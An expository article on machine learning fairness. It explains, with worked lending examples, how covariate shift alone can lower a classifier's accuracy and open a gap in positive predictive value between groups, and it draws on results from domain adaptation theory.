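# Does Covariate Shift Alone Compromise Predictive Parity?

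## What are covariate shift, concept shift and predictive parity?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applicants into likely or unlikely to repay. Most classifiers today come from machine learning, in which a program fits the rule to past cases with known outcomes. The new cases it is then used on may not resemble the old ones. For example, a hospital may buy a diagnostic tool built from another hospital's patients. Researchers call such a mismatch dataset shift or distribution shift. In covariate shift, the type that looks the most harmless, the mix of cases changes, but cases of any given kind turn out as they did before.

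Predictive parity is a criterion from research on algorithmic fairness, which compares how a classifier performs for different groups of people, such as men and women. It requires that positive predictions come true equally often in every group. A bank might find that its classifier satisfies predictive parity between two groups, then start using it somewhere else. Could predictive parity fail there merely because different people apply?

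### A bank and its applicants

The bank records a few facts about each applicant, such as income, debts and years in the current job. These are the inputs X, also called covariates, hence the name covariate shift. The bank wants to predict the label Y, which is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. Each applicant also belongs to a subgroup A, such as a sex or an age band, which the bank may or may not use in its model.

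The model turns the inputs into a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold t. So the classifier is h(x) = 1 when score(x) ≥ t, and h(x) = 0 otherwise. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes the same arrangement with FICO scores, a common American credit score. Lowering the threshold gives loans to more people who would repay, but also to more who wouldn't.

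The score estimates the true risk, r(x), which is the probability that Y = 1 for a person with recorded inputs x. In medicine Y = 1 usually means illness, but for the bank it means repayment, so a high true risk is good. Suppose there are only two kinds of applicant: people with a steady income, of whom 90% repay, and people with an irregular income, of whom 50% do. Then r(steady) = 0.9 and r(irregular) = 0.5. A score that equals the true risk at every input is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other score built from the same inputs predicts better. It will still be wrong about many individuals, because the inputs don't distinguish the irregular earners who repay from those who don't. Where the true risk also depends on the subgroup, r_g(x) is its value inside group g.

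### Which part of the data moves

The source is the population on which the bank trained and checked its classifier, and the target is the population on which it uses the classifier now. Each has a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the share of people with each combination of inputs and label. It factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Here P(X) is the mix of applicants, and P(Y|X) is the true risk given an applicant's features. P(Y) is the overall share of people who repay, and P(X|Y) is the mix of features among repayers and among defaulters.

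In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Say the bank opens a branch in a fishing town where most people have irregular incomes, but steady earners there still repay 90% of the time and irregular earners 50%.

In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so some researchers call it Y|X-shift. For example, after a recession begins, irregular earners with the same forms as before might repay only 35% of the time.

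In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, more of a clinic's patients have flu in January than in June, but people with flu have the same symptoms in both months.

These shifts are easy to confuse. If half of the bank's old applicants had steady incomes and half had irregular ones, 70% of them repaid. If only 20% of applicants in the fishing town have steady incomes, 58% repay. The overall rate has dropped by 12 points although neither group has become less likely to repay, and a manager who saw only the two totals might suspect concept shift. This is not label shift either, even though P(Y) has changed. Steady earners made up 64% of repayers in the source but make up 31% in the town, so P(X|Y) has changed too. Label shift can also cause confusion because it normally changes P(Y|X). For example, a given cough is more likely to be flu when flu is common.

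Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift in 2000. His definition, which Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) quote in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, covers only the change in the inputs, whose density differs between the observed data and the data used for evaluation. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues add that the distribution of outputs given inputs remains unchanged. Amos Storkey illustrates this in the book's opening chapter with smoking and lung cancer. A ban on smoking in public places may change people's habits, but it doesn't change the risk for a person with given habits, so Storkey concludes that the prediction for that person should stay the same.

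Definitions of these terms have varied. In a 2012 review, Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected definitions of covariate shift and found one in which P(Y|X) changes, the reverse of the current meaning. They proposed the current wording and renamed what most people then called concept drift as concept shift. They also reserved covariate shift for problems where the inputs cause the label, and required P(X) to stay constant during a concept shift. The definitions given here drop both restrictions. They don't depend on whether the inputs cause the label, and they allow P(X) to change during a concept shift, as the mix of applicants surely would in a recession.

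The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) defines covariate shift still more loosely, as any change in P(X), with no condition on P(Y|X). This definition doesn't suit the present question because it doesn't isolate the effect of a change in inputs. For example, a recession that changed both who applies for loans and how likely similar applicants are to repay would count as covariate shift.

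### Measuring a classifier group by group

Suppose the bank runs an experiment. It lends to 100 people from each of two groups whatever their scores, and compares the outcomes with what the classifier had recommended. (Without some such experiment the bank never learns whether the people it turns down would have repaid.) The result is a confusion matrix, a table that counts right and wrong predictions of each type:

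| | Group 1, repaid | Group 1, defaulted | Group 2, repaid | Group 2, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: approve | 45 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Classifier: refuse | 15 | 35 | 10 | 50 |

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. It is (45 + 35)/100 = 80% in group 1 and (30 + 50)/100 = 80% in group 2, so the accuracy gap, the difference between the two, is zero.

Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of people with a positive prediction who really have label 1. Many machine learning papers call it precision. In group 1 it is 45/50 = 90%, and in group 2 it is 30/40 = 75%. Predictive parity means equal PPV across groups:

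P(Y = 1 | h = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | h = 1, A = 2)

This is the definition that Chouldechova (2017) gives in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and the bank's classifier fails it by 15 points.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive prediction across groups. The classifier also fails this criterion, because it approves 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups. The true positive rate, the share of repayers whom the classifier approves, is 75% in both groups (45/60 and 30/40). The false positive rate, the share of defaulters whom it approves, is 12.5% in group 1 (5/40) and 16.7% in group 2 (10/60), so the classifier fails equalized odds.

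PPV and the true positive rate have the same numerator, and people often confuse them. For a bank, PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay, while the true positive rate is the share of repaying applicants who were approved. *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* associates predictive parity with the decision maker's perspective, since a lender cares how many of its loans will go bad. An applicant who was refused but would have repaid has more reason to care about the true positive rate.

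Calibration concerns the score rather than the yes-or-no decision. A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who get score s, a share s has label 1. If the bank gave everybody it approved a score of 0.9, that score would be right for group 1, where 90% of them repay, but too high for group 2, where 75% do. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) has an equivalent condition for bins, that in each group the scores of the people in a bin must add up to the expected number of positives. Chouldechova uses "calibration" for a weaker condition, that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in both groups, whatever that rate is. She also points out that applying a threshold to a well-calibrated score can violate predictive parity.

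Calibration also doesn't guarantee a good score. If the bank gave all its old applicants a score of 0.7, the score would be calibrated over that population as a whole, because 70% of them repaid, but it would be useless for telling applicants apart. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that every Bayes-optimal score is calibrated, but not every calibrated score is Bayes-optimal.

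### Where "predictive parity" came from, and what else people mean by it

Tang et al. (2022), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, credit predictive parity to a report by Dieterich and colleagues. That report was part of a public argument about COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that scores criminal defendants by how likely they are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that both sides had their numbers right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool with equal PPV cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

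The term *predictive parity* is easy to misuse. One online glossary of AI terms defines it as equal accuracy across groups, then adds that false positive and false negative rates should be similar, which is equalized odds. The classifier in the bank's table has exactly equal accuracy in the two groups but violates predictive parity, because one approval in ten goes bad in group 1 and one in four in group 2.

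Scholars' definitions vary too, though less widely. In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023), predictive parity is Chouldechova's calibration, which means that groups have the same outcome rate at each score. Other authors call this sufficiency. According to *Fairness Metrics* (2020), some authors also require equal negative predictive value, the share of people with a negative prediction who have label 0. The bank would fail that test as well, with 70% in group 1 and 83% in group 2. Equal PPV is still the usual meaning, and recent work such as *FairBED* (2026) uses it. Below, predictive parity means equal PPV, not equal accuracy.

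### Shift between populations and shift between groups

Researchers use "covariate shift" for two different comparisons. The one discussed so far is between source and target. The other is between groups within a single population, with the classifier still used where it was developed. Suppose 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 have steady incomes, and in both groups steady earners repay 90% of the time and irregular earners 50%. The mix of incomes differs between the groups, but people with the same type of income have the same true risk in either group. Pfohl and colleagues call this covariate shift across subgroups. In symbols, P(X|A) depends on A but P(Y|X,A) = P(Y|X).

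Papers on keeping a classifier fair after deployment usually define covariate shift by comparing the source and target populations. In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020) and *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023), P(Y|X,A) is the same in both, while the distribution of inputs and group membership changes. The 2023 paper highlights an asymmetric case in which one group's inputs shift and the other's don't. This happens when the training data cover one group thoroughly and the other only partly, so the target includes many people from the second group of a kind missing from the source.

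The two conditions are independent. Covariate shift between populations requires that r_g(x) be the same in source and target for each group g. Covariate shift between groups requires that r_1(x) = r_2(x). Suppose irregular earners in group 1 repay 60% of the time, because their families help in ways the form doesn't record, and those in group 2 repay 50% of the time. If both rates also hold in the fishing town, there is covariate shift between the populations but not between the groups.

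Whether a change counts as covariate shift depends on which inputs are recorded. In this example, suppose the irregular earners were split evenly between the groups in the source, but are 20% group 1 and 80% group 2 in the target. A bank that doesn't record group membership will see the repayment rate for irregular earners fall from 55% to 52%, which is concept shift relative to its inputs. A bank that does record group membership will see only a change in who applies, which is covariate shift.

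Comparing subgroups and comparing datasets share much of their mathematics, and neither is a new kind of problem. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) likens explaining a performance gap to the work economists began in the 1970s, when they split income gaps between groups into a part due to different characteristics and a part due to different outcomes for the same characteristics. People who compare subgroups are mostly looking for groups that a model serves badly, while people who compare datasets more often want to know why performance changed. To explain such a change, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides the change between source and target into a covariate part and an outcome part.

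Under covariate shift alone, r_g(x) stays fixed for every group and only the mix of inputs changes from source to target. The question is whether this can lower the classifier's accuracy, and whether it can open a PPV gap between groups that had equal PPV in the source. Accuracy and PPV are averages over the people being classified, so they can change even when the right prediction for each person stays the same, as in Storkey's smoking example. The simplest case is a fixed classifier, with the same score and threshold before and after, where any change in accuracy or PPV must come from a change in who is being classified. The question is harder if the bank retrains the classifier on its source data to suit the new applicants, since the best rule may then change too. Whether a PPV gap that arises this way would make the classifier unfair is a separate and disputed question.

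## Can a change in inputs alone lower a classifier's accuracy?

It can, and a little arithmetic is enough to show it. Suppose a credit union has a classifier that is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones. While 80% of its applicants are salaried, the classifier's accuracy is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90

The credit union then opens in a district where only 20% of applicants are salaried. Accuracy there is

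0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75

Accuracy has dropped by 15 points, although the classifier is the same and salaried and self-employed people each repay as often as before.

### Error at one input and error on average

A fixed classifier's chance of error at an input x depends on its prediction there and on the true risk:

e(x) = 1 − r(x) if h(x) = 1, and e(x) = r(x) if h(x) = 0

The mix of applicants, P(X), appears nowhere in this formula. Covariate shift changes P(X) and leaves r(x) alone, so e(x) is the same in source and target. But accuracy depends on the average error, which is the sum of P(x) · e(x) over all inputs, and the mix does appear there. The change in average error is

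error in target − error in source = Σ [P_T(x) − P_S(x)] · e(x)

In the credit union's case, the share of self-employed applicants grows by 60 percentage points, and the classifier's error rate is 25 points higher for them than for other applicants, so its overall error rate rises by 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If the classifier were equally accurate on both groups, the change in mix wouldn't affect its overall accuracy.

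The formula also allows a change in inputs to raise accuracy. If a lender started in the self-employed district and expanded into the salaried one, its accuracy would rise from 75% to 90%, and its modelling team might wrongly get the credit.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* writes the change in average loss more generally, for shifts of any type:

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

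Here 0 is the source and 1 is the target. Z₀ is the expected loss at each input under the source's outcome distribution, and Z₁ is the same under the target's. Under covariate shift Z₁ = Z₀, so the last term is zero and the whole change in expected loss comes from the change in the mix of inputs.

Because e(x) carries over, the credit union could have predicted the drop in accuracy before it opened the new branch. It could have given each old salaried applicant a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each old self-employed applicant a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The reweighted error is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.30 = 0.25, which equals the error in the new district. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) calls this identity "a classic trick", and it is the basis of importance weighting.

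### Why covariate shift can look harmless

In Storkey's smoking example, from the book that Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues edited, the prediction for each person stays the same, but the model's accuracy can still change. Suppose a model is almost always right about people who have never smoked, because so few of them get lung cancer, and often wrong about heavy smokers. Its accuracy will rise if a smoking ban makes heavy smokers rarer and fall if a fashion for cigarettes makes them more common, even though the risk at each level of smoking stays the same.

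Some covariate shifts do little damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, illustrate this with points in a square with sides of length 1. Apart from a little random noise, a point has label 1 if it lies more than half a unit from one corner. The source points spread evenly over the square, while the target points crowd toward that corner, so the share with label 0 rises from about 20% to about 48%. A classifier that has learned the boundary still does well, because the boundary hasn't moved. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore want an alarm to go off only when the error grows by more than some tolerated amount, not whenever the inputs look different. Their method needs at least some true labels from the target.

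How much accuracy falls also depends on the model. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) gives an example from character recognition. Moving the characters around in the image typically hurts a fully connected network, which has to learn each position separately, but barely affects a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere.

### What the error bounds guarantee

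Theorists of domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a classifier from a source to a target, have worked out limits on how bad the damage can get. The best-known limits come from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They describe each population by its distribution of inputs, D, and its labelling function, f, which gives the probability of label 1 at each input. For any classifier h, they prove that

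ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{ E_S|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, E_T|f_S(x) − f_T(x)| }

The left side is the target error, and ε_S(h) is the source error, which the lender can measure. The distance d₁ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two input distributions assign to the same set of inputs. The last term is the average disagreement between the two labelling functions, over the source or the target, whichever is smaller. Under covariate shift the labelling functions agree, so this term is zero.

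For the credit union, the source error is 0.10. Self-employed applicants have probability 0.2 in the source and 0.8 in the target, so d₁ is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The theorem therefore guarantees that the target error is at most 130%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. The proof also works without the factor of 2, which lowers the bound to 70%, still far above the actual target error of 25%.

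The limit is so high because it has to hold for every classifier, including one that is always right about salaried applicants and always wrong about self-employed ones. That classifier's error would rise from 20% to 80%, the full 0.6 that the limit allows. The credit union's own classifier is only 25 points worse on self-employed applicants, so its error rises by a quarter as much.

This is why an upper bound can't show that harm occurs. It rules out only errors above a certain level, so the error could still fall. The distance d₁ doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. If we swap the source and target districts, d₁ is still 1.2, but the error falls from 25% to 10%.

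Ben-David and colleagues complain that d₁ "unnecessarily inflates the bound" and that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples. They offer a second bound, which (leaving out a term for sampling error) is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

H is the set of classifiers that the learner may choose from, and d_HΔH is computed only over sets of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree. One can estimate it without target labels, roughly by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases and measuring how well it does. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

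Covariate shift does not make λ zero. Even the best possible classifier for the credit union errs on 10% of applicants in the source and 25% in the target, so λ is at least 0.35. With only two kinds of applicant, the new distance is no smaller than the old one, and the limit comes to 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.35 = 105%. The bound is tighter where H is simple and the inputs are complicated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the bound "not a magic transfer theorem", because if no single classifier does well in both populations, making their inputs look alike won't lower the target error.

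### Harder inputs

A classifier that is right about everybody has e(x) = 0 everywhere, so no change in the mix of inputs can lower its accuracy. This is possible only if the inputs fully determine the label, which they never do in lending.

A lender can do no better than a rule that makes the best possible prediction at each input. The bank has such a rule if it approves steady earners and refuses irregular ones. This rule is right about the 90% of steady earners who repay and the 50% of irregular earners who don't. Its accuracy is 70% in the source, where the two kinds are equally common, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58% in the fishing town, where 80% of applicants have irregular incomes.

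So the bank has lost 12 points of accuracy because outcomes are harder to predict from the new inputs. No other rule using the same inputs could do better. Retraining on a million loans from the town wouldn't help, but asking applicants for another fact, such as their savings, might.

Theorists measure the other way of losing accuracy by regret, or excess risk, which is the target error of the classifier in use minus that of the best one available. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) defines it this way, comparing a fitted model with the best member of its model class. The bank's regret in the fishing town is zero.

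### Regret and misspecified models

If the "available" rules include every function of the inputs, the best rule stays the same under covariate shift because it depends only on r(x). But real models come from a limited class, and the best model in that class may depend on who applies.

Say an online lender's model can only set an income cutoff and approve everybody above it. Its low-income applicants are mostly students whose parents help them repay, so they are good risks, better than people with middling incomes:

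| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who repay | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| Share of source applicants | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of target applicants | 60% | 10% | 30% |

In the source, the best cutoff approves only high incomes and classifies 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 75% of applicants correctly. In the target, perhaps a university city, the same cutoff classifies only 46% correctly, while a lower one that approves everybody would classify 78% correctly, so the lender's regret is 32 points. The new applicants are no harder to predict, since a more flexible rule that approved low and high incomes and refused the middle would score 81% in the source and 82% in the target.

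The cutoff model is misspecified, meaning that the model class does not contain the true relation between inputs and outcomes. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) uses this standard definition. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) shows that with a misspecified model and plenty of data, the best fit for the target comes from weighting each source case by how common its inputs are in the target relative to the source. With a correct model, the ordinary unweighted fit is best.

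The same thing happens when we fit a straight line to a curve. If the true relationship is y = x², the best straight line has slope 1 when the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 when they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Each line suits its own range but fits the other poorly. Storkey uses a similar illustration to argue that adjusting for covariate shift is a computational convenience, because it lets a modeller fit a simple model where the new cases lie instead of building a richer one that would hold everywhere.

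*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof that a change in inputs alone does not change which parameters are best, provided the model class contains the true probabilities of outcomes given inputs. At any single input, the true parameters have the highest expected log-likelihood, a standard measure of how well probabilities fit outcomes. They therefore also have the highest average over any mix of inputs.

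That argument assumes unlimited data. For finite samples, Ge and colleagues find that the regret of the ordinary fit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n once the sample is large enough, where n is the number of source cases. The multiplier is Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹), which compares the information that target and source data carry about the model's parameters. It is large when target predictions depend heavily on a parameter that is hard to estimate from the source data. No other method that learns from source labels alone can beat the ordinary fit by more than a constant factor.

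Ge and colleagues think that this case is increasingly the relevant one, since large modern models are flexible enough to be "approximately" well-specified. But *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that a small misspecification can do a lot of harm. In a numerical version of the paper's construction, model A's score is off by 0.05 at every input, while model B is exactly right on 96% of source cases and off by 0.25 on the other 4%. Both have an average squared error of 0.0025 in the source, so a tiny difference can lead the training procedure to choose B, even with infinite data. If the target then consists entirely of cases like the 4%, B's squared error is 0.0625, which is 25 times A's.

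Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification, and they also found a way to avoid it. Their algorithm compares two candidate models only on inputs where the two differ by more than a set amount, so B gets no credit for its tiny advantage over most of the source. It needs no information about the target. So part of the regret that people blame on a shift belongs to the training method. (These results concern errors in a score. A lender loses accuracy only where the error pushes the score across its threshold.)

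Recent theory has mostly sought methods that work without knowing how wrong the model is. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, blend fits that correct for the shift to different degrees, because a full correction can let a few heavily weighted cases dominate. They prove that the blend stays close to the ordinary fit when a linear model is correct, and that with enough data it does as well as the best possible blend when the model is wrong. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) assumes no fixed formula, only that the true relation is smooth. Its estimator doesn't require knowledge of how source and target differ. In many settings its error shrinks about as fast as that of the better of two simpler estimators, one trained only on source data and the other only on target data.

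*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) also restates a result of Ben-David and colleagues as a bound on regret. Under covariate shift, and ignoring sampling error, regret is at most d₁, which is twice the total variation distance. For the online lender, this bound is 100 points, while the actual regret is 32.

### Inputs the classifier never saw

Everything so far assumes overlap. Now suppose the bank has never had an applicant from a fishing crew. Crews might repay 90% of the time, or 10%. The bank's records are the same in both cases, so it will make the same decision in both. If it approves crews, it errs 10% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, and if it refuses them, the figures swap. Covariate shift may still hold, meaning that crews repay at the same rate everywhere, but the bank never learned that rate.

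*From Approximation to Emergence* draws the general conclusion that a learner with only source labels can't guarantee low error on both of two such targets. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) likewise finds adaptation impossible without overlap or some other assumption. The usual assumption is that new inputs resemble old ones in some relevant respect, and a popular family of methods searches for that respect automatically. A neural network transforms the inputs into a new set of features, called a representation, in which source and target cases look alike, while a classifier trained on those features keeps the source error low. One such method, DANN, trains a second network to tell the two populations apart and trains the first to prevent this. The bounds seem to support this approach, since it shrinks their first two terms.

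Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, built a small example in which learning an invariant representation fails completely. Each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 if they are above −1/2. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 if they are below 3/2. A single rule, predicting 1 only for numbers between −1/2 and 3/2, classifies every input correctly in both populations.

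Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both populations evenly between 0 and 1, so they are perfectly aligned. But a source case at −0.3, which has label 1, moves to 0.7, and so does a target case at 1.7, which has label 0. The same conflict occurs at every point. At each one, any classifier that uses the new number is right about one population and wrong about the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. If training drives the source error to zero, the target error is 100%.

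In the second bound of Ben-David and colleagues, the distance has fallen to zero and λ has risen from 0 to 1. Training can't reveal the rise in λ, because measuring it requires target labels. The transformation created a concept shift by removing the information that distinguished the two populations. A lender could do something similar by deleting "region" from its forms to make its old and new applicants look the same.

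Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the sum of the source and target errors, which applies whenever label shares differ between source and target by more than the representations do. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from it that aligning representations is "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ. But the limit can be very low. With label shares of 70% and 58%, as in the bank's source and the fishing town, perfect alignment implies a combined error of at least about half a percentage point. In experiments on handwritten and photographed digits, Zhao and colleagues saw DANN's target accuracy climb within the first ten iterations, then slowly decline while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theorem, but the datasets differ in more than their label shares.

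Whether the example started out as covariate shift depends on the choice of labelling functions. Zhao and colleagues choose two that disagree, which makes the disagreement term in their version of the bound 1/2. But no input occurs in both populations, so the single perfect rule could serve as the labelling function for both, and the term would then be zero. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this ambiguity is general. Where the target has inputs that the source lacks, the source's labelling function can take any value on those inputs, so the term is undefined and can't be estimated from data.

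They propose a replacement that pairs source inputs with target inputs, keeping the total distance between pairs as small as possible, and measures how much the label probabilities differ within pairs. The result always has a single value, and labelled samples from both populations are enough to estimate it. However, it is not zero under covariate shift. In the bank's case, 30% of source applicants are steady earners paired with irregular earners in the fishing town, whose chance of repaying is 0.4 lower. In its simplest form the measure would therefore give a concept shift of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, although neither kind of earner has become any less likely to repay.

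## Can a change in inputs alone break predictive parity?

Yes, even if every score the classifier gives is exactly right. Accuracy changed with the mix of applicants because it is an average over all of them. PPV is an average over only the people who get a positive prediction, so it depends on the mix among those people.

### PPV as an average of true risks

Take the members of group g whom a lender approves. Someone with inputs x repays with probability r_g(x). Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of repayers, and dividing by the number of approved people gives the PPV:

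PPV_g = Σ P_g(x) · h(x) · r_g(x) / Σ P_g(x) · h(x)

P_g(x) is the share of group g that has inputs x. The decision h(x) is 1 for approved applicants and 0 for refused ones, so refused applicants drop out of both sums. The derivation assumes that the decision depends only on the recorded inputs. If a loan officer could overrule the classifier after meeting the applicants, approved applicants with inputs x might repay at a rate other than r_g(x).

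If q_g(x) is the share of the group's approved members who have inputs x, then PPV_g = Σ q_g(x) · r_g(x).

*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) proves a version of this standard result, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains it graphically. If we plot the distribution of true risk in a group and draw a vertical line at the threshold, the PPV is the mean risk to the right of the line.

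Under covariate shift r_g(x) stays fixed, so PPV can change only through q_g(x):

PPV in target − PPV in source = Σ [q_T(x) − q_S(x)] · r(x)

This has the same form as the formula for the change in average error, with true risk in place of the chance of error. A change in the mix of refused applicants does not affect it.

Mishler and Dalmasso study the reverse case. They keep the population the same and let the classifier change the lender's decisions, which changes outcomes, and therefore r_g(x), because a loan makes it easier to buy a home. They mention that a classifier may "naturally" become unfair in a different population, but don't pursue it.

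### A nine-point gap with no change in repayment

Suppose a lender sorts applicants by credit record. People with a recent default repay 20% of the time, people with a thin record (few past loans) 60%, and people with a long, clean record 90%. These rates are the same in groups A and B and in every city. The lender's score equals the true probability of repayment, and it approves everyone who scores at least 0.5.

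| | Recent default | Thin record | Long record | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20% | 60% | 90% | |
| Decision | refuse | approve | approve | |
| Group A, source and target | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Group B, source | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Group B, target | 50% | 40% | 10% | 66% |

In the source population, out of every 1,000 applicants from either group, the lender approves 250 with thin records, of whom 150 repay, and 250 with long records, of whom 225 repay. In both groups, 375 of the 500 approved applicants repay, so the PPV is 75% for each and predictive parity holds.

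The lender then opens in a city where many members of group B have recently arrived in the country and haven't had time to build a record. Out of 1,000 group B applicants there, it approves 400 with thin records, of whom 240 repay, and 100 with long records, of whom 90 repay. Now 330 out of 500 repay, so group B's PPV is 66%, while group A's is still 75%. Applicants with a given record are no less likely to repay than before, and the lender applies the same rule to everyone. The lender couldn't detect the change from its approval rates, because it still approves half of each group.

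*Fairness under Covariate Shift* calls this one-sided kind of shift asymmetric. If group A's approved applicants had group B's new mix of 80% thin records and 20% long ones, their PPV would also be 66%, so the mix accounts for the whole gap.

*Fairness Metrics* has an almost identical table, which compares two groups at one time. The scores are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the cutoff is 0.49. Each group has 100 people, 60 of whom are approved. In the orange group, 20 of them have the middle score and 40 have the top score, and the blue group has the reverse. So 40 orange borrowers repay but only 35 blue ones do, and the PPVs are 67% and 58%. The paper uses the table to show that calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity. If the two columns were instead one group at two dates, the table would show covariate shift.

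Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, point out that this problem is specific to criteria of this type. If a score satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds, a yes-or-no decision made by thresholding it does too. But even if a score is calibrated within groups, or equals the true risk, a single threshold will generally break predictive parity. (Their version of predictive parity requires equal PPV and an equal false omission rate, the share of people with a negative prediction who have label 1.) This happens because calibration concerns people with the same score, while a threshold pools people with different scores, and the mix of scores in the pool may differ between groups.

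### How far PPV can move

In the example, 30% of group B's approvals moved from long records to thin ones, where the chance of repayment is 0.3 lower. The drop in PPV was therefore 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. More generally,

|PPV in target − PPV in source| ≤ (r_max − r_min) · TV(q_S, q_T)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest true risks among accepted inputs. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of |q_T(x) − q_S(x)|. It is the share of approved people we would have to replace with people who have different inputs to turn the old mix into the new one.

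Among the approved, the kinds of input that become more common gain a total share of TV, and the others lose the same total because shares add up to 1. The gains raise PPV by at most TV · r_max, and the losses lower it by at least TV · r_min. PPV can therefore rise by at most TV · (r_max − r_min) and, by the same argument with the roles reversed, can fall by at most that much.

PPV changes by the full amount the bound allows when all the growth is at one extreme of risk and all the shrinkage is at the other. This always happens when only two kinds of input are accepted, so the bound is exact for the lender. With more kinds, it can be looser. If the lender also had applicants with a 75% chance of repaying, and the 30% had moved from long records to this group, PPV would have dropped by 4.5 points, but the bound would still allow 9 if some thin-record applicants remained among the approved.

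The bound depends on the change among approved people, which can be much larger than the change in the whole group. In the example, 15% of group B's applicants changed kind, but because the lender approves half of the group, the change among approved people was 30%. In general, the change among approved people is at most the change in the whole group divided by the approval rate (the larger one, if it differs between source and target). So a given shift can change PPV most when a classifier approves few people. If 95% of a group had recent defaults, 2.5% thin records and 2.5% long ones, and the last two figures became 3.5% and 1.5%, only 1% of applicants would have changed kind, but PPV would fall from 75% to 69%.

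Demographic parity behaves differently. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, bound how much it can worsen under covariate shift. For a given amount of reweighting of the inputs, their bound is largest when the classifier approves half of a group. Their general framework allows many measures of disparity, but for covariate shift they work out only demographic parity and equal opportunity (equal true positive rates), not PPV.

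The threshold t also limits the effect of a shift when the score equals the true risk. Everyone approved then has a true risk of at least t, so no shift can push a group's PPV below t or open a gap wider than 1 − t. With a cutoff of 0.9, the gap can't exceed 10 points. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that any score calibrated within groups keeps each group's PPV at or above the cutoff. But a score that is calibrated in the source without equaling the true risk may not be calibrated in the target. If the lender had given thin and long records the same score of 0.75, that score would have been calibrated in the source, and a cutoff of 0.7 would have led to the same approvals. In the new city, group B's PPV would still be 66%, below the cutoff.

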